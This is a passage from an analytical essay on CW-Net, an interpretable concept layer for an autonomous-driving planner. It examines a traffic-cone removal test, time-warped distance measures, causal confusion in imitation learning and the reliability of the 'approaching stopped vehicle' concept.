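Peng's (2025) University of Virginia master's thesis, *Enhancing Interpretability in Autonomous Driving Models*, is perhaps the closest to CW-Net of the other recent work. Peng added a concept layer to an already trained driving model, and its accuracy stayed similar or improved. The method differs from CW-Net mainly in how it produces labels. It uses existing image-recognition models to find objects in each frame and combines their output into concept labels, so researchers can change the list of concepts without relabelling the data by hand. Errors in those recognition models would presumably end up in the labels.

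Driving concepts also involve time, and a single image can't show whether the car is approaching another vehicle or whether that vehicle is standing still. *Towards Safer and Understandable Driver Intention Prediction* (2025) criticises earlier concept methods for failing to model inputs that change over time, and finds that methods which get their concepts from language models miss position and direction. CW-Net avoids much of this problem because C comes after HiVT has summarised the other road users' recent movement, and each zᵢ includes a path over the next few seconds.

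Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, look for concepts in almost the same place as CW-Net, just before a driving model scores its candidate trajectories, but without naming them in advance. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a list of numbers as a combination of a few active features. The version they chose had 256 features, with 64 active at a time. They then inferred what each feature might represent from the scenes that activated it most strongly. This method can find factors that nobody thought to list, but the names are interpretations made afterward, and some features have no clear meaning.

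Several features responded to a car ahead. One of them also influenced the model's score for obeying traffic lights, probably because a vehicle close in front often means a junction is near. The model had learned this association, although a car ahead doesn't indicate the colour of the light. In another scene, a feature for the yellow markings at left turns was highly active but counted against the chosen trajectory, which went straight on. A display that listed only active features would have presented those markings as a reason for the choice.

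Motzkus and Bernhard tested such influences directly by switching features off. Inserting the autoencoder had lowered the model's overall driving score from 0.524 to 0.496. When they switched off three features that seemed to have a bad influence, the score rose to 0.593. The car stayed in the drivable area more often and had fewer collisions, but its progress score fell from 0.64 to 0.54.

The same kind of intervention would work on CW-Net. Engineers could take a recording of the car approaching the cone, hold ASV at a low value for every candidate trajectory and use R′ to choose again. If the new choice kept the car moving, they would know that the planner's choice to stop depended on ASV.

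## What the removal test measured

To test the driver's explanation, the team removed the cone, left the network unchanged, and repeated the drive. They checked whether the car still stopped and whether ASV still rose beforehand.

### The order of events

The safety driver had thought the cone was causing the car's repeated stops. According to Kenny and colleagues, however, ASV peaked on the display shortly before the car stopped. This gave the people in the car a new hypothesis, that the planner was treating the scene as an approach to a stopped vehicle and the cone was not causing the stops.

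With the cone removed, the car stopped at the same place again, and the ASV peak before the stop looked much like the earlier one.

CW-Net's display gave the team a reason to try moving the cone and something to measure besides whether the car stopped, though a tester who suspected the cone could have moved it without the display. Kenny told MIT News that real-time data of this kind "lets you test the system during deployment".

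### Removing a suspected cause

A removal test repeats a drive with one suspected cause removed and everything else kept as similar as possible. If the car still stops, the thing removed was not necessary for the stop. The driver's explanation implied that the car would drive on without the cone, but it still stopped.

The new hypothesis did not by itself predict a second stop. The planner might have been treating the cone as a stopped vehicle. In that case the display would have been right about the planner's response, but removing the cone would have lowered ASV and let the car continue. To predict a second stop, the team also had to suppose that something other than the cone was raising ASV. Because they recorded ASV as well as the stop, the test had four possible outcomes:

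| | ASV peaks again | ASV stays low |
|---|---|---|
| The car stops | Neither the stop nor the ASV peak needed the cone | The stop needed neither the cone nor the ASV peak |
| The car drives on | The stop needed the cone, and an ASV peak alone was not enough | The cone may have caused both, for example because the planner took it for a vehicle |

With the cone removed, the car stopped and ASV peaked again, so the cone was not necessary for either. This rules out both the driver's simpler explanation and the idea that the planner was mistaking the cone for a vehicle. The result does not identify what did stop the car, because nothing else about the place or the software had changed.

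The repeated stop is also fairly robust to possible differences between the two drives, such as a change in the light or a slightly different starting position. If the car had driven on with the cone gone, such a difference could have been the reason, and the team would have had to put the cone back to see whether the stop returned. Since the car stopped again, a difference could undermine the result only by introducing a new cause for stopping at exactly the same spot, which is unlikely.

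The cone could be unnecessary for the stop without being irrelevant to it. Suppose the cone and something else at that spot could each stop the car on their own. The car would then still stop with the cone removed, and a driver who concluded that it ignores cones would be wrong. Putting the cone on a stretch of the course where the car normally doesn't stop would test this.

### The number of runs

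The first preprint doesn't give the number of runs with the cone or without it. This barely weakens the main conclusion, because even one stop without the cone shows that the car could stop there without it.

The number of passes matters more for the claim that the cone made no difference. A car that stops on half of its passes without the cone would stop on three out of three one time in eight, and on ten out of ten about one time in a thousand. If the team made only one pass without the cone, the cone could still have doubled the chance of stopping. Ten stops in ten passes would all but rule that out.

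### Aligning two runs

To show that the two stops were alike, the team compared the records of ASV and speed from the drives. Subtracting one record from the other second by second would make two nearly identical stops look different if the car set off slightly later or drove slightly slower in one drive.

Kenny and colleagues say they time-warped the records but don't name the algorithm. They probably used dynamic time warping, the standard method, which stretches parts of either record until the two match as closely as possible and then adds up the remaining differences. Engineers first developed it for speech recognition, where two people may say the same word at different speeds.

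Herrmann and Webb (2021), in *Amercing*, set out the rules for a valid alignment. It must pair the first readings of the two records with each other, and do the same with the last. In between, it moves forward through one record or both, one reading at a time. It can pair one reading with several in the other record, which is how the stretching works.

Take two invented runs, with speeds in metres per second and one reading per second. Run A is 5, 4, 2, 0. Run B is 5, 5, 4, 2, 0, the same stop with one extra second of driving before it. The algorithm fills in a grid with one row for each reading in A and one column for each reading in B. Each cell holds the lowest total cost of aligning the two runs up to that point:

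D(i, j) = (aᵢ − bⱼ)² + min[D(i−1, j−1), D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1)]

Here aᵢ is the i-th speed in run A and bⱼ is the j-th speed in run B. The squared term measures how much those two readings differ, and the minimum is the smallest running total among the neighbouring cells. In the top row and the left column, the formula uses only the neighbours that exist.

| A \ B | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
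| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 35 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 20 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 35 | 35 | 20 | 4 | 0 |

The bottom right cell gives the total for both full runs, which is 0. The best alignment pairs the single 5 in A with both 5s in B, and every later reading then matches exactly.

The team measured the remaining difference as an L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. In this example, that distance is also 0. Without warping, run A needs an extra zero at the end to make the lengths equal, so the comparison is between 5, 4, 2, 0, 0 and 5, 5, 4, 2, 0. The differences are 0, 1, 2, 2 and 0, their squares add up to 9, and the distance is 3.

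### What warping hides

Herrmann and Webb warn that dynamic time warping can be too permissive. They give three series, each with five 1s and a single −1 in a different position, and the method assigns every pair a distance of 0. For records of equal length, the distance with warping is never larger than the point-by-point distance, so a small distance is weaker evidence of similarity when warping is used.

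Two speed records can have a small warped distance even if the stopping points are far apart, which limits what the speed comparison can show about the cone. Suppose the car's speeds, in metres per second, are 5, 4, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 in one run and 5, 5, 5, 5, 4, 2, 0 in another. If each speed lasts for one second, the car travels 15 metres farther in the second run before it stops. The warped distance is still 0, whereas the point-by-point distance is 7.4. The statement that the car stopped at the same place therefore has to be based on the car's position.

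Warping also hides how hard the car braked. A gentle stop with speeds of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 and a sharp one with speeds of 5, 3, 1, 0 differ by only 1.4. Almost any two smooth stops from the same speed will look similar by this measure, whatever caused them.

Some variants limit the stretching. One allows matches only within a fixed window of time. Herrmann and Webb's variant adds a fixed penalty each time the alignment stretches a record. If the penalty is modest, it would be added six times in the example of the early and late stops, three times while the second car is still cruising and three times after the first has stopped. Either variant would suit the cone runs better than unlimited warping, since the timing of the ASV peak relative to the stop is part of what the team wanted to compare.

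### The reported distances

Kenny and colleagues report a distance of 1.12 for ASV and 1.6 for speed between the drives with and without the cone. The average distance for random events was above 200.

If the team warped the random events in the same way, the method's flexibility can't explain the gap, because it could stretch those records just as freely and they still ended up far apart. The two cone-test records were clearly much more alike than two arbitrary pieces of driving.

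That standard is easy to meet, though, when the same car approaches the same point on the same course. A better baseline would be the distance between two runs that both had the cone in place. If such runs typically differed by about 1 in ASV, a distance of 1.12 would mean that removing the cone made no measurable difference. If they typically differed by 0.2, removing it would have changed the ASV record noticeably, even though the car still stopped.

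Researchers in other fields routinely make this kind of comparison. *Quantifying the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Engineered Cardiac Microbundles* (2026), a study of laboratory-grown heart tissue, measures how uniformly a tissue sample moves by computing the warped distance between every pair of its 924 records, or 426,426 pairs. Even five runs with the cone would have given ten pairs, enough to estimate roughly how much the car's behavior varied between runs.

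The heart-tissue study also deals with scaling, which the preprint leaves out. It normalised its records before comparing them, because larger movements alone would otherwise have produced larger distances. Speed has the same problem. A distance of 1.6 in metres per second becomes 5.8 in kilometres per hour, and comparing a slow approach on a test course with a drive on a fast road will give a large number without revealing anything about stops. Longer records also tend to give larger distances, because they contain more differences to add up.

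The average of 200 is hard to interpret without the scaling. Two ASV readings can't differ by more than 1, so an L2 distance of 200 between ASV records would take at least 40,000 readings. At ten readings a second, that is more than an hour with one record at 0 and the other at 1. Perhaps the average applies only to speed, or the team rescaled ASV first. They may also have left out the square root. *DQS* (2025), a paper on detecting anomalies in data, takes the root when it computes a warped distance, but Herrmann and Webb do not. Without the root, a total of 200 would still require at least 20 seconds of this maximum difference.

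Suppose the figure of 1.12 is an ordinary L2 distance on the scale from 0 to 1, again with ten readings a second. If the difference was spread evenly over ten seconds, it was about 0.11 per reading, which a person watching the display would hardly notice. But five readings that each differ by 0.5 also give 1.12, so a half-second peak could have reached 0.8 in one run and only 0.3 in the other, with everything else identical. The team reported that the two peaks were similar, which counts against this possibility, so the shape of the records is better evidence here than the single number.

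The ASV distance is more informative than the speed distance, which mostly shows that the car slowed down and stopped both times, as everyone in it already knew. The ASV record could have come out differently even though the car stopped again, but apparently it didn't.

### ASV and slowing in the other tests

The team also found this pattern beyond the cone stop. Across the tests, spikes in ASV above 0.5 coincided with falling speed. Above that value, the classifier rates the concept as more likely than not to apply.

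A signal that tends to accompany slowing can warn a safety driver, whatever the explanation. But the association doesn't show that ASV caused the slowing. In ordinary driving, a real stopped vehicle would raise ASV and could also make other parts of the system brake, such as Lab2Car or the rule-based safety systems. ASV and braking would then occur together even if the planner's reward layer gave ASV no weight.

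The influence could also run in the other direction, because ASV depends on the candidate trajectory as well as the scene. Human drivers slow to a halt behind a stopped vehicle, so if the planner chose a similar trajectory for some other reason, that choice could itself produce a high ASV value on the display. ASV peaked before the car stopped, but this doesn't settle the direction of influence, because the planner also has to choose a slowing trajectory before the car can follow it.

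The phantom-braking event that Kenny and colleagues traced to the trajectory generator is an example of the problem. ASV was active when the car braked but did not cause the braking, and they left this fourth case out of their main set of examples. A simple count of ASV spikes that coincided with falling speed would not distinguish it from a case in which ASV had made the planner stop. The event is also roughly what one would expect if the planner picked a stop for lack of a good alternative and ASV was high because the chosen trajectory was a stop.

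An experiment that changed ASV itself, while keeping the scene and the candidates the same, could separate these possibilities. A successful repair could also help. Tomov writes that the explanation allowed the researchers to "ultimately resolve the car's quirk", but doesn't say what they changed. If they altered one component and the car then drove past the spot, that would be better evidence about the cause than removing the cone, which could only rule a cause out.

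## What else could have stopped the car

The removal test showed that the car didn't need the cone to stop, which leaves several other possible causes. They differ in what the car's logs and the ASV record would show:

| Possible cause | Perception's list of objects | The planner's choice | ASV before the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| False vehicle from perception | Contains a vehicle that isn't there | A stop | High |
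| Misleading cue in the scene | Correct | A stop, although good moving trajectories were available | High |
| Poor candidate trajectories | Correct | A stop, for lack of anything better | Can be high |
| Safety rule | Correct, or contains a false object | Keep moving, at least until the brakes come on | No reason to rise |

Something else about the place, such as a map error, could have set off any of these. That would explain why the car kept stopping at one spot, but not which part of the software was at fault.

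Removing the cone doesn't show which of the four causes stopped the car, because any of them would stop it again if the trigger was something other than the cone. The ASV peak helps only a little, since it counts against a safety rule but fits the other three about equally well.

### A false vehicle from perception

A false vehicle on the perception system's list could raise ASV and stop the car, but something fixed at the spot would have to produce it on every pass. A reflective surface could do that. In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), mirrors made the lidar of a real car, driven by the open-source system Autoware, register a vehicle where there was none. With the mirrors at 30 degrees, the phantom appeared only when the car was within a few metres of them, and the planner ordered an emergency stop. In other trials the car stopped long before it reached the intersection, so the stopping point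 depended on the angle between the car and the mirrors. If an accidental reflection stopped the Motional car, approaching along a different line should have moved the stopping point or prevented the stop.

A phantom can stop a car even if the software doesn't label it a vehicle. *MirrorGuard* (2026), which presents a defence against such reflections, reports tests on 216 real lidar scans containing a phantom. At a confidence threshold of 0.35, one object detector labelled the phantom a car in 13 scans and another did so in 4. But a simpler method that groups nearby lidar points could turn the reflections into obstacles, and Autoware's planner stops for any obstacle in its path, whatever the label. In the Motional car, an unlabelled obstacle might have triggered a safety rule and left ASV low. If the perception system was at fault at the cone, the ASV peak suggests that it had listed a vehicle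 rather than an unlabelled obstacle.

The people in the car could have checked whether perception had detected a false vehicle, because the dashboard showed perception's detections as well as CW-Net's concepts. The first preprint doesn't report whether a vehicle appeared on the dashboard at the cone, but they probably saw no false one. A vehicle displayed on an empty stretch of road would have been the obvious explanation, and the team would have had little reason to present the stop as an example of the planner's reasoning. This is weak evidence that a perception error is less likely than a fault in the planner.

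### A shortage of good trajectories

In the fourth phantom-braking case, which Kenny and colleagues left out of their main results, the trajectory generator had failed. The omission is reasonable because their study is about how the planner scores trajectories, and CW-Net doesn't explain the generator. But the case is very useful for understanding the cone stop. Judging by the published descriptions, a passenger would have seen much the same thing both times, as the car braked with nothing in the way and the display showed "approaching stopped vehicle".

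The preprint also attributes higher ASV values on the large track to the generator. Values that are somewhat too high everywhere can't explain a peak at one spot. But ASV could have peaked there if the generator did especially badly at that point, perhaps because the mapped lane or the route ended soon after it.

A generator fault would also explain why the stop was so repeatable. In the original planner, Phan-Minh and colleagues gave the generator only the car's own state, the route and the map, so its output didn't depend on other road users or a cone beside the road. If the newer generator takes similar inputs, it would produce nearly the same 143 trajectories each time the car reached the same point at the same speed.

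The team could test this on a recording by adding one hand-made trajectory that continues along the lane at a steady speed, and having the planner score it with the others. If the planner selected the new trajectory, the generator had failed to supply a good option. If it still selected a stop, the fault was in the scoring or in the information the scoring used.

The researchers had diagnosed the fourth case, so they could presumably have done something similar for the cone. They may have checked the generator and found nothing wrong, which would explain why they kept the cone case among their main examples, but the preprint gives no comparable diagnosis for it.

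### A stop outside the planner

The cyclist case shows what the display looks like when the planner isn't responsible for a stop. A backup system stopped the car for the cyclist each time, so the probability of the cyclist concept stayed below 1%.

The accounts differ on why the planner ignored the cyclist. MIT AeroAstro writes that the model "wasn't properly configured to detect the cyclist". Kenny and colleagues suggest that the training data may have had too few scenes with cyclists, or that the focal loss had not worked well enough. These faults need different fixes, because more training scenes won't help a planner that receives no information about cyclists. Missing input is the better explanation, because a planner with cyclist data but too little training would more likely produce low and uneven values than values that stay close to zero.

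If a backup system had also stopped the car at the cone, there would have been no particular reason for ASV to rise beforehand. The peak is therefore evidence against this explanation, but it doesn't rule it out. A safety rule could have applied the brakes first, and the planner could then have chosen slowing trajectories that raised ASV. The logs would show whether ASV rose before the braking began.

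A rule can also hold a car at an empty spot because of an error in the software's records. *SafePlanner* (2026) describes such a fault in Apollo, the driving system of the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo stops a car by placing a virtual wall in front of it. At a stop sign, the software ignores the wall once the car has met the requirements for moving on, but only in stop-sign mode. In one test, the software recalculated the route near the sign and switched to its ordinary lane-following mode, but the wall remained and the car never set off again.

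Lab2Car, the wrapper that turned the planner's choice into a drivable path, could cause a similar stop if its map were wrong. Heim and colleagues represent the map as a grid of cells labeled drivable or non-drivable. At regular points along the planned path, the software measures the distance to the nearest non-drivable cell on each side. If a few cells near the path were mislabeled as non-drivable, the space around the path would look too narrow on every pass, and removing objects from the road would make no difference.

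Heim and colleagues also took recordings of real drives and recomputed the car's trajectory with Lab2Car in a different setting. Doing the same for the cone drive with the map limits switched off would show whether the map had caused the stop.

### The pick-up zone

At a passenger pick-up zone, the car stayed still and the display indicated parked cars. In this case the parked cars were really there, and the self-driving car drove on once the team had moved it away from them.

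The parked cars are a likely cause, but moving the test car changed its position in the lane and perhaps its angle to the road, as well as its distance from them. That also changed the trajectories that the generator could offer. The generator may have had no good trajectory from the first position and found one from the second. Moving the parked cars instead of the test car would have been a cleaner test. The planner was also slow to start from a standstill in simulation, so part of the wait may have been unrelated to the parked cars.

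This test used the parallel variant of CW-Net, whose concepts had no effect on the driving. The team still got a useful idea from the display about what to change.

The case shows that this planner can keep the car stopped where a human driver would probably carry on. It also suggests that a parked vehicle could have made the car stop near the cone. A private course or lot may have vehicles parked some way from the car's path, and the perception system would correctly list them. A planner that misjudged their position could treat one as a stopped vehicle ahead. The accounts of the cone test don't describe what else was around the course.

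### How imitation can teach the wrong cue

Tomov doesn't describe how training data could make the planner "hallucinate" a stopped vehicle, but a likely mechanism is "causal confusion", which researchers have studied for years. The training data for a system that learns by imitation includes what the scene looked like and what a human did, but not which part of the scene the human was responding to.

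*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. A network learns to drive from video that shows the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict braking very well from the light alone, so it may learn to brake when the light is on and largely ignore pedestrians. When it drives by itself, the light stays off until it brakes, so the light can't prompt it to start braking.

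The difference can be written with two probabilities, where A is the driver's action and X is a feature of the scene:

P(A | X): how often the driver takes the action when the feature is present in the recordings

P(A | do(X)): how often the driver would take the action if someone put the feature there deliberately

For the dashboard light, the first probability is close to 1. The second is the driver's ordinary rate of braking, because switching on the light doesn't make anyone brake. Recordings directly provide only the first, but a planner that has to handle new situations needs the second.

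Standard tests often miss the problem because they use the same kind of recordings as the training data. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from an earlier experiment in which networks learned to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One network received the car's recent path as well as the current scene, and it predicted held-out human driving better than a network without that history. But when the two networks drove, the one with the history covered 145 units of distance and had 6.5 collisions, while the other covered 269 units and had 3.4 collisions. The network with the history drove worse probably because the car's past motion was such an easy way to predict what came next.

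Their remedy is to train a single network that can drive under many different assumptions about which features matter. Each assumption is a list G of ones and zeros, with one entry per feature:

π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G)

Here f is the network, π_G is the way it drives under assumption G, and ⊙ multiplies each feature by its entry in G, so the network can't use any feature marked with a zero. With 10 features there are 1,024 possible lists. The researchers look for the best list by comparing how well different versions drive, or by asking an expert what to do in scenes where the versions disagree. Removing the cone was a similar experiment with one feature on a real course.

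Motional's planner scores whole trajectories instead of copying a driver's pedal movements, but it has the same problem because its training favours stopping whenever the human driver stopped, whatever the reason.

A planner can rely on the wrong cue and still match the human almost every time in training. As an invented example, suppose the recordings contain 1,000 moments in which the car is moving slowly along a narrow lane towards a stopped vehicle, and the human always stops. In another 20 moments, the lane ahead is empty and the human drives on. A planner that stops whenever it is moving slowly in a narrow lane, without checking for a vehicle, will match the human in 98% of these moments. On an empty test course, it will still stop in every such lane, even though nothing is ahead.

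The focal loss gives the planner some protection. If the planner assigns a probability of 95% to stopping in all 1,020 moments, the ordinary penalties add up to about 51 for the routine moments and 60 for the 20 exceptions. The focal loss reduces the routine total to 0.13 but the exception total only to 54, so nearly all of the penalty that training tries to reduce comes from the exceptions. This works only if the recordings contain exceptions. If every slow, narrow lane in the data had a stopped vehicle in it, the wrong rule would fit as well as the right one. The planner in the cone tests learned from far less driving than the original planner, and a smaller collection will usually contain fewer exceptions.

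### Shortcuts in recent driving planners

Causal confusion is still a problem in newer systems. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) calls it a persistent challenge and lists several attempts to reduce it, including one that randomly hides the car's past motion during training. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) summarises other researchers' findings that learned planners take shortcuts by copying the human's previous action or relying too much on the car's own state or the navigation target.

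*PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) is the work most relevant to the cone. Its planner, like Motional's, receives a list of objects instead of camera images, so the researchers could move or delete an object and see how the plan changed. They trained the planner in the driving simulator CARLA on about 500,000 samples from a rule-based expert driver.

In one experiment, researchers rearranged a construction site. The planner had learned to steer around the site when it blocked the car's lane, but it planned the same manoeuvre when they moved the site to the opposite lane or beside the road. When they deleted the cones and left the warning sign, the planner did not react. It had learned a fixed response to the cones without learning to check whether anything was in the way. So a planner can depend heavily on traffic cones, and in this case removing them did change its plan.

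Another experiment resembles Motional's account of a hallucinated vehicle. In one CARLA scenario, a parked car always pulls out in front of the approaching car. The planner learned to slow down before the parked car moved, apparently because it recognised the scenario from the arrangement of parked cars. Gerstenecker and colleagues write that the planner sometimes "hallucinates the reason for braking" and that this can lead to random braking.

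They then moved the planner's car closer to the parked car in small steps. The planner reduced its target speed as the gap shrank to about 6 metres. At closer distances, it planned to drive at 36 kilometres per hour, straight into the parked car's path. In training, the other car had always pulled out by then, so the planner had not been trained on this situation. A learned cue can therefore change a planner's behaviour abruptly at a particular position, as it would have to do to explain why a car keeps stopping at one spot.

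These shortcuts are probably more extreme than anything in Motional's planner. CARLA repeats a limited number of scripted scenarios, and its expert driver responds in nearly the same way each time. Human driving in Las Vegas is much more varied, so it is more likely to include cases that contradict a false cue.

But planners trained on real driving have the problem too. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, describe how a planner might learn to slow down near a particular building facade because human drivers often slowed there in the recordings. To look for such habits in a finished planner, they remove one object at a time from its input and measure how far the plan moves:

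rᵢ = ‖f(Q, e) − f(Q without i, e)‖

Q is the set of objects and map elements, e is the car's own state, and f gives the planned path. A large rᵢ means the plan depends on object i. That could be reasonable, so the method also estimates how plausible it is that the object should affect the car, based on whether it is in the car's path and how soon the two could collide. In its simplest form, the score for a suspicious object is its relative influence multiplied by one minus its plausibility. An object with an influence of 0.9 and a plausibility of 0.1 gets 0.81. A vehicle directly ahead with the same influence and a plausibility of 0.95 gets 0.045, and the full method sets scores like that to zero.

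Guo and colleagues applied this to SparseDrive, a planner trained on real recordings. On average, road users that could physically matter had 9.5 times as much influence as those that couldn't. But in some frames, an irrelevant road user shifted the plan as much as a genuine cause did. Suppressing the irrelevant road users changed the usual measures of planning error by less than 0.1 metres. A planner can therefore do well on average and still react to the wrong thing at a particular spot.

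The same procedure could test whether the stop in the cone recording depended on a parked vehicle or part of the map. It would be less useful if the stop depended on something about the car itself.

The car's speed is one possible cause. In the 2022 Las Vegas dataset, the car went faster than 9.64 metres per second (about 35 kilometres per hour) in only about 18% of the scenes, largely because of heavy traffic. When the car drove slowly in those recordings, other vehicles were often close by, whereas a car on a private course can drive slowly with nobody around. Phan-Minh and colleagues had also removed scenes in which the driver changed lanes or moved far from the lane. The original planner was therefore trained on many examples of slowing down for an obstacle and few of driving around one, though this may not be true of the later planner.

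The car's recent motion is another possible cause. The original planner used the car's movement over the past second, and its comfort score fell from 0.840 to 0.697 without this input. The input helps the car drive smoothly, but it could also prolong a mistake. If perception falsely detected an object for half a second, the car might begin to slow, and the planner might then continue to a stop because slowing cars in its training data usually kept slowing. Both perception and the planner would then have contributed.

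Finally, the layout of the place alone may have stopped the car. *Driving on Memory* (2026) examines how well a planner can score on driving benchmarks using stored information about the fixed surroundings, with no view of current traffic. It also cites earlier work in which a planner with no perception at all got competitive scores from the car's own state, its past path and a navigation command. If these inputs predict human driving so well, a network trained on recordings of human drivers may well learn to rely on them. It could then stop where the lanes and kerbs resemble places where those drivers usually queued.

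### Which explanation is most likely

No one has traced the cone stop to a particular cue. The most plausible explanations are a misleading cue learned in training and a shortage of good trajectories. Both fit the repeated stop and the ASV peak without assuming that the perception system falsely detected the same vehicle on every pass. The team's fourth case also shows that the generator could fail while ASV was active. A perception error is less likely but possible, and a safety rule acting alone fits the ASV peak worst.

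Tomov's explanation is probably right if it means the planner had learned something misleading from its data. It doesn't identify what in the scene the planner mistook for the approach to a stopped vehicle, or mention the generator.

Motional has not published details of the repair, but they could help narrow down the cause. If new training scenes fixed the problem, a learned cue would be the best explanation, whereas a correction to the map or the generator would suggest a different cause. The problem may also have disappeared when engineers replaced several parts of the planner at once, in which case even Motional may not know exactly what stopped the car.

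## Whether "approaching stopped vehicle" means what it says

The team's explanation of the cone stop depends on ASV, which peaked before the car stopped both with the cone and without it. The explanation includes two claims, that the high ASV value made the planner choose to stop, and that the planner had in some sense mistaken an empty road for one with a stopped vehicle on it. CW-Net's design gives some support to the first claim. The second depends on how well the ASV value corresponds to approaching a stopped vehicle, and in the first preprint the correspondence is poor.

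### Causal faithfulness

In the version of CW-Net whose concepts determine the driving, "approaching stopped vehicle" can be the true reason for a stop even when no vehicle is there, because R′ uses only the concept values. Similarly, a driver who brakes after mistaking a plastic bag for a dog can truthfully give the dog as the reason.

Kenny says in MIT AeroAstro's account that causal faithfulness "provides certain guarantees around the explanations". The guarantee is that R′ receives no information about the scene except the concept values. This property defines the models in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). But the design doesn't prevent R′ from giving a concept very little weight in a particular choice, or C from giving a concept a high value when its name doesn't apply.

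The systems that Tomov contrasts with CW-Net explain themselves in ordinary sentences and have no such guarantee. If someone showed a language model a video of the cone drive and asked why the car had stopped, it would probably name the cone, as the safety driver did, because the cone was the obvious unusual object and cars often slow down near cones. The planner would have played no part in that answer. The answer could still be right, but no one could tell from its fluent wording alone.

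Explanations taken from inside a network can have a similar problem. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the example of attention weights, the numbers that set how much each part of the input counts in some networks. Researchers often treat these weights as the causes of an output, despite strong evidence that they don't generally reflect how the network produced it.

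CW-Net avoids this problem for its numbers but not for the names attached to them, because a name like "approaching stopped vehicle" is also an explanation in words. Only C's training connects those words to the number.

### How often ASV is right

Kenny and colleagues tested C on examples that they had kept out of its training. For ASV, the first preprint gives an accuracy of 0.55, meaning that C classified 55% of all examples correctly. It gives a precision of 0.20, meaning that 20% of C's ASV detections were right, and a recall of 0.89, meaning that C detected 89% of real ASV cases.

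These figures let us work out how often ASV gives a false alarm. Let P be the number of real cases in 1,000 examples. C detects 0.89P of them and misses 0.11P. Only one detection in five is right, so there are four false alarms for every case detected, or 3.56P in total. Adding the misses gives 3.67P mistakes. An accuracy of 0.55 means 450 mistakes, so P is about 123.

| | ASV detected | ASV not detected | Total |
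|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching a stopped vehicle | 109 | 14 | 123 |
| Not approaching one | 436 | 441 | 877 |
| Total | 545 | 455 | 1,000 |

This table is calculated from rounded figures and does not appear in the team's published results. Because of the rounding, the number of real cases could be from about 117 to 128, but the false-alarm rate stays within about a percentage point of 50%. ASV therefore fires in roughly half of the examples in which the car isn't approaching a stopped vehicle.

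The chance that the car really is approaching a stopped vehicle rises only from 12% to 20% when C detects ASV, and falls to 3% when it doesn't. So the display is much better at ruling out a stopped vehicle than at indicating one, but at the cone the team relied on a high value. In the cyclist test they relied on a low value, although the ASV figures don't show how reliable the cyclist concept is.

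An ASV value also can't be read as an ordinary probability. The team presumably counted a detection whenever the value was above 0.5. If the values were accurate probabilities, more than half of those detections would have been right, but only a fifth were.

An ASV value above 0.5 on an empty road therefore needs no special cause. The repeated peak at one spot is more interesting, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because C's errors aren't random from one pass to the next. The same encoding always produces the same value, so a car that returns to the same place at the same speed will tend to get the same false alarm. The peaks show that something about the place or the approach raised ASV, but it need not have resembled a vehicle.

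ASV may have been more or less reliable in the car than in this test. The held-out examples may include many candidate trajectories from each scene, whereas the display presumably showed only the concepts for the chosen trajectory. The preprint reports higher ASV values on the large test track, which suggests more false alarms there. MIT AeroAstro writes that the large training dataset lets CW-Net identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings. This claim is hard to reconcile with the preprint's figures for ASV, unless it refers to the other concepts or a later version. According to The Rundown, the published study's supplementary results still show errors in concept classification.

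### What the false alarms reveal about the planner

Kenny and colleagues argue that poor separation between concepts is useful information about the planner. Suppose the encoder E produces almost the same zᵢ when the car creeps towards a parked van as when it creeps along an empty lane. Then no classifier could separate the two situations, and neither could the original reward layer R. The planner would tend to stop in both because E barely distinguishes them, and C's false alarm would have revealed this.

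This is a good argument if the fault lies in zᵢ. But C could also produce many false alarms from an encoding that separates the situations well:

- The team may have made missed cases count for more than false alarms in training, which is common when one label is rare. High recall with low precision is the usual result.
- C may be too small to extract the distinction, or the trajectory loss may have pulled it away from accurate labels.
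- The labels may be stricter than the name. If a vehicle rolling forward at walking pace doesn't count as stopped, some of the 436 false alarms are near misses that a passenger would accept.

C could also have learned something that usually accompanies a stopped vehicle. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) examined which parts of the input such models used for their concepts and found nothing that corresponded to the concepts' meanings. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) found that models did learn to use the relevant parts of an image when the labels were accurate and the concepts didn't always occur together. The second condition is hard to meet in city driving, because a stopped vehicle ahead nearly always comes with slowing down. Unless the training data has enough cars slowing on clear roads, little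 in training would teach C to distinguish a stopped vehicle from a slowing trajectory.

The team could locate the fault without driving the car again by training a larger classifier on the stored zᵢ values, for ASV alone and with no trajectory loss. If the new classifier still gave a false alarm in half of the negative examples, the encoding probably doesn't contain the distinction, and their argument would hold for ASV. If it did much better, the encoding contained the distinction and C had failed to detect it.

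### How leakage works

Accuracy depends only on whether a value is above or below 0.5, so 0.62 and 0.97 both count as detections of ASV. But R′ receives the exact value and can respond differently to each. The difference between them may reflect something unrelated to stopped vehicles.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed how easily this happens. They trained a network to judge whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, using images that contained no 4s or 5s, so the right answer to both questions was always no. They then trained a second network to tell whether each digit was odd or even from the first network's two outputs alone. It was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, even though the first network had been trained without the odd-or-even task. Some digits look more like a 4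 or a 5 than others do, so the outputs varied slightly from digit to digit, and those variations held information about whether the digit was odd or even.

CW-Net's training goes further, because the trajectory loss rewards C for passing on whatever helps R′ copy the planner. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues tested this kind of joint training with a concept missing. The model had to judge whether at least two of three numbers were positive, but it had concepts for only two of them. It scored 0.999, where 1 is a perfect ranking of the examples. An ordinary network given the correct labels for those two concepts scored 0.875. The jointly trained model's values for the two concepts also contained information about the third number.

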